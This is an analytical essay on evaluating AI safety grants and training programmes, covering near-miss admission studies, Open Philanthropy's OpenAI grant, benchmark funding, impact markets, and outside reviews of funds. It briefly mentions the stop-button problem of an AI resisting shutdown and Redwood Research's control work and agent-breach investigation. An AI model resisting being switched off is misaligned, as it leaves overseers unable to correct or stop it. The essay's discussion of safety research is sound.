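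The assessment has no comparison group either. Some of the eight might have started publishing on AI safety without the camp, particularly because the field was growing. Two directors of the assessors' firm, Arb Research, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community, though Holton carried out the investigation independently. The assessors cite Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp had produced. Yagudin and Leech also took part in both of Sempere's comparison experiments.

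### Two counterfactuals

To work out what a training programme added, an evaluator has to find out whether its graduates would have entered the field anyway, and whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled their jobs. Suppose 60 out of 100 graduates go on to work in AI safety. If 45 of them would have done so without the programme, it caused 15 placements. If equally good applicants would have taken 10 of those 15 jobs, employers are better off in only five cases. The other ten placements may still have done some good, for instance if the displaced applicants found other useful work in the field.

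None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second question, which matters more if there are already plenty of applicants. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026 and thought the field was short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* similarly argues that roles in advocacy and running organisations are more neglected than research.

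Thomas-Walters suggests that when an organisation hires a graduate, someone should ask the hiring manager who the other finalists were and what would have happened if the graduate hadn't applied.

A programme can also help without adding anyone to the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers faster. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Programmes may also save employers time by screening candidates, which Thomas-Walters accepts as a benefit. A placement rate doesn't measure either benefit, though both can be worth paying for.

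### A near-miss study

Thomas-Walters proposes to answer the first question by comparing people a programme only just accepted with people it only just rejected. According to the audit, all 17 programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they already have the data.

1. The evaluator publishes a definition of success and a plan for the analysis before seeing any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main measure, and publications as a second one.
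2. The programme asks past applicants for consent, or documents another legal basis for using their scores, and the evaluator analyses the data without names.
3. The evaluator picks out the applicants just above and just below the cutoff.
4. Someone looks up what those people went on to do, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally this person doesn't know who got in, though that may be difficult if alumni list the programme on their profiles.
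5. The evaluator compares the two groups.

If 12 of 20 applicants just above the admission cutoff work in AI safety, and 9 of 20 just below it do too, the programme's estimated effect is 15 percentage points. A programme that looked only at its own graduates would report that 60% of them work in AI safety.

With enough applicants, the evaluator can use a more precise method called regression discontinuity. Let $s$ be an applicant's score, $c$ the cutoff, and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect is the jump in the success rate at the cutoff:

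$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] \; - \; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

The evaluator fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Better applicants tend to do better with or without the programme, and the slopes of the lines account for that.

The method assumes that people on either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and rated them again later. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest researchers had started out rated "below average". Small differences in score are therefore probably a poor guide to ability. Economists and sociologists have used such designs to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

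Small cohorts make it hard to measure a programme's effect. With 30 people in each group and a success rate of around half, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 25 percentage points, so a study of one programme could easily miss a large effect. Pooling several programmes to get 300 people in each group would reduce the margin to about 8 points, but it would give only an average effect, which would be of little help to a funder choosing between two programmes.

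A commenter from ML4Good, another training programme, pointed out that the study would compare the 15th-best applicant with the 16th, when the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff. This may be true, but the study couldn't show it. Saving an exceptional researcher a year could be worth more than everything the programme does for people near the cutoff. As Thomas-Walters acknowledges, the result would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but might not show whether the programme should exist.

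Kidd raised two practical objections to an experiment in which MATS would admit some of its best applicants at random. MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait for people who expect very powerful AI within years. Its mentors are also unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they might leave if they couldn't choose. These are good arguments against a lottery, but Thomas-Walters's study would avoid both problems by using past applicants and leaving admissions unchanged. The mentors' choices do complicate that study in another way. When a mentor picks a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, no clean score cutoff separates admitted from rejected applicants, and the mentor may have noticed something not reflected in the score.

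Another commenter worried that a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. Registering the plan publicly in advance would make this harder. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### When a successful grant may do harm

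A near-miss study could show that a programme put more people into AI jobs, but some of those jobs may speed up the technology the funder is worried about. The best-known dispute about this risk is over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

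Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted a say in how the organisation handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

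Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy itself thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading AI research group, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. The grant is hard to score on the second question. OpenAI remained a leader, which made a board seat more valuable, but someone who thinks OpenAI's progress made the world less safe would count the same fact against the grant. In a 2023 comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Nick Laing complained that the case for the grant didn't mention that it might speed up dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask, before any renewal, whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk, which could have covered this.

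A defender of the grant, quoted in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. The defender thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the money, and would probably have raised its next round sooner or received more from its other funders. The defender also said that Karnofsky had pushed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it's hard to establish what any one board member changed.

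Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract major investment. If OpenAI could already afford $N$ draws, then another $30 million raised its chance of success by

$$0.99^{N}\left(1 - 0.99^{30}\right)$$

That is 26 percentage points with no other money, about 9.5 points with $100 million of other money, and practically zero with $1 billion. OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, so the disagreement is largely about how much of that OpenAI could have used. The defender also thought the urn was a bad model, because investors often fund a laboratory based on its story and some smaller milestones.

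The defence is fairly convincing about the money, but it doesn't address Hoffman's argument that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the deal's benefit to OpenAI was endorsement as a safety project. Nobody has a good way to measure the value of that endorsement. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor.

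*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) criticised two Open Philanthropy grants. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI agents write software. The professor in charge also worked on building such agents.

Open Philanthropy had considered this risk. Before inviting applications, its programme officer Ajeya Cotra told 47 senior people in AI safety that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, and asked whether it would still do more good than harm. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra reports that 30 replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Those 25 would be a majority of the 47 even if everyone who didn't reply was opposed. But these were predictions from people the funder had chosen, and about 37% of those who answered felt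 torn or found the question complicated.

Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* later reported that British and American government institutes had used two benchmarks from this funding round, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test AI models before release. Such use is an obvious proxy for success, but a widely used benchmark also gives developers a target to aim at. One person who replied to defun thought developers would otherwise have found targets about as good, so the benefit to public understanding was more likely than the harm to depend on the benchmarks. Wide use is a good sign if that's right, but if it's wrong, the benchmarks that look most successful may also have done the most to speed up AI.

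### Paying for results afterwards

Funders could avoid some of the guesswork by paying for work after it has succeeded. Holton and Yagudin call such prizes "pull" mechanisms because they draw people towards a goal, whereas training programmes push them. But a researcher without savings can't wait for a prize. In an impact market, investors pay for the work at the start in exchange for a claim on any later reward. If a project costs $20,000 and investors see a 20% chance that a funder will pay $150,000 for the results, the claim is worth $30,000 on average, so it is worth buying. The investors lose money on failed projects, and the funder has to judge only what has already happened.

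Judging what results are worth is still the hard part in AI safety. A funder who paid for results in 2021 would have had to decide what Miles's extra views were worth. Paying for popular benchmarks would have required deciding whether they had helped. Investors would learn to back whatever the funder tends to reward.

A market that pays for good results can also reward investment in harmful projects, because investors can't lose more than they put in. A $20,000 project that is equally likely to do $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm would do $100,000 of harm on average. But if a funder pays in full for good results and charges nothing for bad ones, investors can expect $50,000 back. The funder could refuse to reward projects that looked too dangerous at the start, but would then have to judge projects in advance, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

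In response to the review of the LTFF's grants, the head of EA Funds proposed paying $2,000 for any evaluation of the organization's funds that scored more than 120 in readers' votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, whatever the evaluation concluded. The forum's readers would have been the judges, and the proposer admitted that people could game the votes.

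## Outside reviews and the dispute over accountability

Donors who don't want to rely on funders' judgment have few outside reviews to consult. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* lists two people who had reviewed AI safety organisations one by one, the pseudonymous writer Larks and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had published only their criteria.

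### What reviewers could see

Larks reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021 and compared each organisation's output with its budget. This works only for organisations that publish. MIRI began keeping most of its new research private in 2018, and Larks, who had donated to it for years, decided not to donate that year because it disclosed too little. In 2021, Sempere reviewed organisations working to improve the long-term future to see whether their impact could be quantified, but too many questions about each organisation were still open.

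In 2023, anonymous critics with contacts in the field wrote about two research groups, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and called Redwood's research underwhelming for a group with so much funding. Redwood has since become known for influential work on using AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their motives. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and has investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents. The critics may have been right about the early research, but their verdict was a poor guide to Redwood's later work. However, Redwood's reputation and large grant also reflect only other people's opinions of it.

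Mowshowitz saw more than most reviewers, having served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) was the first guide based on that work, and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) is the latest full edition. Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours but still did not have time to investigate every promising application seriously, and relied heavily on rules of thumb. The guide gives each organisation a high, medium or low confidence rating, and even a low rating is meant as praise.

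The guide silently leaves out organisations that Mowshowitz considers a poor use of extra money or that a frank opinion might hurt. It also leaves out some that Mowshowitz didn't know well enough or that asked not to appear. A donor therefore can't tell whether Mowshowitz thought a missing organisation was bad. Mowshowitz does disclose conflicts of interest. The top pick is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, and Mowshowitz sits on the board of a nonprofit that used to house it.

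On 1 December 2026, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offered a shorter update because there had been no time to renew the guide that season. The update focuses on Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Lightcone Infrastructure where donors can defer to evaluators "with strong track records". For AI safety, those records must consist of proxies and reputation.

### Ten days per fund

Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, tries to evaluate the organisations that choose where donations go. According to *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), nobody had independently evaluated these organisations before. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes the first round, which included the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. The team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

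Townsend (2023) reports in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that the evaluation team read some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, as well as Longview's internal procedures and a list of advisers. Longview had anonymised some key considerations because they were sensitive. The team saw only one proposal that Longview had examined thoroughly and then not funded, so it learned little about how Longview turns projects down.

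Longview's fund often supported projects that someone else would otherwise have paid for, so the value of a donation depended partly on how well Longview coordinated with other funders. Townsend saw plenty of indirect evidence that it coordinated well, but had not checked detailed examples. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written the fund's public communications. It stopped writing them during the evaluation.

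The team concluded that both funds had sound procedures and recommended both, but it did not measure how their grants had affected the risk. The recommendation was also weaker than donors might think. The team had originally described its standard as reliably finding the most cost-effective opportunities. After outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to do that, the team explained that it had meant, roughly, that none of the options it had evaluated was clearly better, and it had evaluated two in catastrophic risk.

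Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund and split its own money for this area equally between them. Ten days may not be enough to find a difference, so this doesn't show that the funds were equally good. In animal welfare, the same kind of review put EA Funds' grant programme slightly ahead of a rival's. The team could check GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations, but for Longview it had to rely on procedures and the arguments for some of the grants. Townsend notes that experts in Longview's field often disagree about whether a grant's effect is positive or negative.

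A donor later complained that Giving What We Can presented these funds alongside its global health recommendations without making clear how much weaker the evidence was. The researcher who wrote the two fund reports replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, which doesn't have to mean giving to the most thoroughly vetted option. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously might still prefer the LTFF to a better-studied health charity. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but the donor was asking for clearer labels, which would still leave people free to give to the funds.

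Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that its team approached eight evaluators it might assess in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. The team aimed to have results by December, but Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page still describes the fund as unevaluated. Because the fund covers nuclear weapons, even a favourable result wouldn't help a donor choose between AI safety funds.

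The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has agreed to a review in early 2027, once it has made enough grants to examine. Giving What We Can doesn't think its verdict on the LTFF applies to the new fund, because the new fund has different managers and a slightly different remit. It does count in the new fund's favour that the LTFF's managers gave it about $1 million that they could have distributed themselves. This is again peer opinion, though these peers gave up control of money to support the fund.

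### The video-game grant

In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the grant had produced little and that Robert Miles had already explained the problem in videos in 2017. It said donors expected rigour comparable to GiveWell's and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's seven years of grants.

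Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he would probably not make it again. But he added that most early-stage projects fail, and that $100,000 pays a competent software engineer for only a few months. He implored donors not to expect GiveWell-style analysis from anyone funding work on the long-term future, and said that anyone who offered it was lying. He suggested that people who wanted that rigour give to global health charities instead, though he expected them to do far less good there.

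A successful game would have been hard to judge too. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips at any cost, attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter didn't know of anyone who had started working on AI safety because of the game, and saw this as evidence against funding such games. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that the game was worth over $100,000. A survey of people in the field could show how many had played it, but not how many would have found those ideas anyway.

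Linch Zhang, another LTFF manager, gave a more practical reason for the lack of rigour. The fund's average grant was about $40,000 and GiveWell's was over $5 million, so nobody should expect the LTFF to put as much work into each grant. Zhang compared the LTFF to a seed funder, which lets projects start so that larger funders can take over the ones that do well.

This is a good argument against spending months on a $40,000 grant. It's a weaker argument against studying 125 such grants together, since they cost as much as one of GiveWell's. A commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation. In the year to March 2023, when the LTFF made 263 grants averaging $34,600, that would have been

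$$0.02 \times 263 \times \$34{,}600 \approx \$182{,}000$$

or about $690 per grant. At $100 an hour, an evaluator could spend seven hours on each, which is enough to find out whether the work happened and to form a rough opinion of it. Zhang's argument also doesn't cover the largest funders. Redwood's $36 million grant is about seven times the size of GiveWell's average.

### The case for written criteria

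Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that tried to persuade the US Congress to act on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, all turned the group down, and it ran out of money to pay its staff. In 2025, Green-Lowe published a long argument that AI safety funders should score applications against written criteria.

Green-Lowe had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants could see in advance how they would earn points. A rehousing programme could get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the results were public. Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to use a similar system, but would let them overrule the total score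 if they explained why in writing.

The rejection letters are the best evidence in Green-Lowe's argument. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's counterfactual impact fell short of its "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations. It doubted the group's political aptitude and thought its lobbying record was better than expected but not compelling. It didn't say in the letter where the bar was or how other applicants compared. Longview wrote that the group was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a standard rejection. Green-Lowe had a stake in the matter, but anyone can read the letters and judge how well they explain the decisions.

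An LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that no functional fund has formal criteria, and Green-Lowe answered with examples of foundations that do. The manager's better objection to a single rubric was that the LTFF deliberately employs people with different principles. Green-Lowe proposes that each grantmaker publish their own rubric.

Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game the targets. Suppose an advocacy group can hold either 20 serious meetings with congressional staff, worth 5 units each, or 100 perfunctory ones, worth half a unit each. The serious meetings are worth twice as much in total, but a funder that counts meetings will score the perfunctory ones five times as high. Green-Lowe would add points for quality, and notes that health inspectors use checklists without restaurants finding ways to cheat. But there is good evidence that clean kitchens prevent food poisoning, and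 nobody has comparable evidence that meetings in Congress prevent AI catastrophes.

A proxy can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. One forum commenter recalled that an organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. A week before the report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

So a rubric would make a funder's decisions more consistent, but they might be consistently wrong. Green-Lowe also discusses scoring grants in "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The fund manager who had suggested the unit later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe replies that if funders can't estimate even the order of magnitude, they should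 fund every plausible project in the best category, which Green-Lowe thinks is advocacy, instead of choosing between individual grants. This doesn't follow, because a funder that uncertain about individual grants has little basis for ranking the categories either.

### Proof of impact and published reasons

A funder can say what it expected a grant to do even when feedback is too weak to prove that the grant lowered the risk of catastrophe. Green-Lowe accepts that AI governance gives grantmakers very little feedback, and sees this as a reason to be more careful about procedure. A funder that practices hits-based giving still needs specific reasons for thinking that a project could turn out very well, as a commenter pointed out in an earlier argument about an Open Philanthropy grant.

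Habryka's frank 2019 explanation of the grant to Alex Turner shows that this is possible. If the LTFF had published a similar paragraph about the video game, saying who was supposed to play it and how likely it was to be finished, readers in 2024 could have compared the result with what the fund originally expected, though they would still have disagreed about how much a good game was worth.

Publishing reasons has drawbacks. Spending an hour on each of the LTFF's 878 applications from the year to March 2023 would have taken one person about 22 working weeks. Public criticism can also hurt rejected applicants. Mowshowitz adds that researchers do worse work when they constantly have to justify themselves, and he recommends unconditional grants to people who have earned a donor's trust. These objections apply more strongly to explaining every small rejection than to explaining a large grant.

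Sometimes a funder may not have recorded its reasons in a form that anyone could publish. Giving What We Can had access to private LTFF material in 2023, and one of its main criticisms was that the fund needed to improve the quantity, quality and diversity of the reasoning it recorded. It attributed this mainly to a lack of grantmaking capacity as applications grew. A written record would also help the fund's own managers, who would otherwise have to judge old decisions from memory.

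### Evaluations that stay private

In the discussion of the training-programme audit, Ryan Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, outsiders may be underestimating how closely grantees are evaluated.

Kidd also argued that these internal evaluations might be better than independent ones. Coefficient Giving employs most of the top AI safety grantmakers, and judging the work takes technical and strategic knowledge that a general evaluator may lack. For example, people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety, and counting papers about it won't settle the disagreement.

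That justifies involving experts, but not keeping their work private. Publication would let other experts find mistakes, as readers could with Sempere's calculation for GovAI, and let programmes learn from one another. Kidd can vouch that the investigations were detailed, but MATS is a grantee, and outsiders can't check whether the conclusions were right. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable and supported a "GiveWell for AI safety". Kidd would fund one if MATS didn't have a conflict of interest.

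*Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives Longview's reason for keeping some of its reports private. Donors giving over $100,000 can use private funds, including one for frontier AI, and receive the reports directly, which allows Longview to support confidential projects and riskier ones. Confidentiality can be a good reason, for instance if a project deals with security weaknesses, but risk is less convincing because donors and critics need to see whether risky projects succeed. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing, was designed to make grants that ordinary donors could understand.

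### Critics outside effective altruism

Outside critics have questioned even GiveWell's evaluations, the standard that AI safety is supposed to fall short of. In a 2024 essay in *Wired*, the philosopher Leif Wenar argued that GiveWell told donors too little about the harm that aid can do. The same complaint applies more strongly to AI safety grants that may speed up AI development.

Other critics are concerned about funders' power. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI policy fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Donors might judge such a programme by how many fellows it places, but the public also has an interest in who pays the people advising its government, however well the programme performs.

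Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Money is one of the ties. Stan describes a possible $40 billion a year in funding that depends on two stock-market listings, and Mowshowitz expected large donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic once they could sell their shares. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may sincerely want those companies restrained, but they would be deciding which of the companies' critics get funded.

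Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since a major AI safety funder supported a group that scrutinised a leading AI company. But this is only one approved grant. To find out whether funders avoid the companies' harshest critics, an outsider would also need to know which applicants were rejected and why, and most rejections leave no public record.
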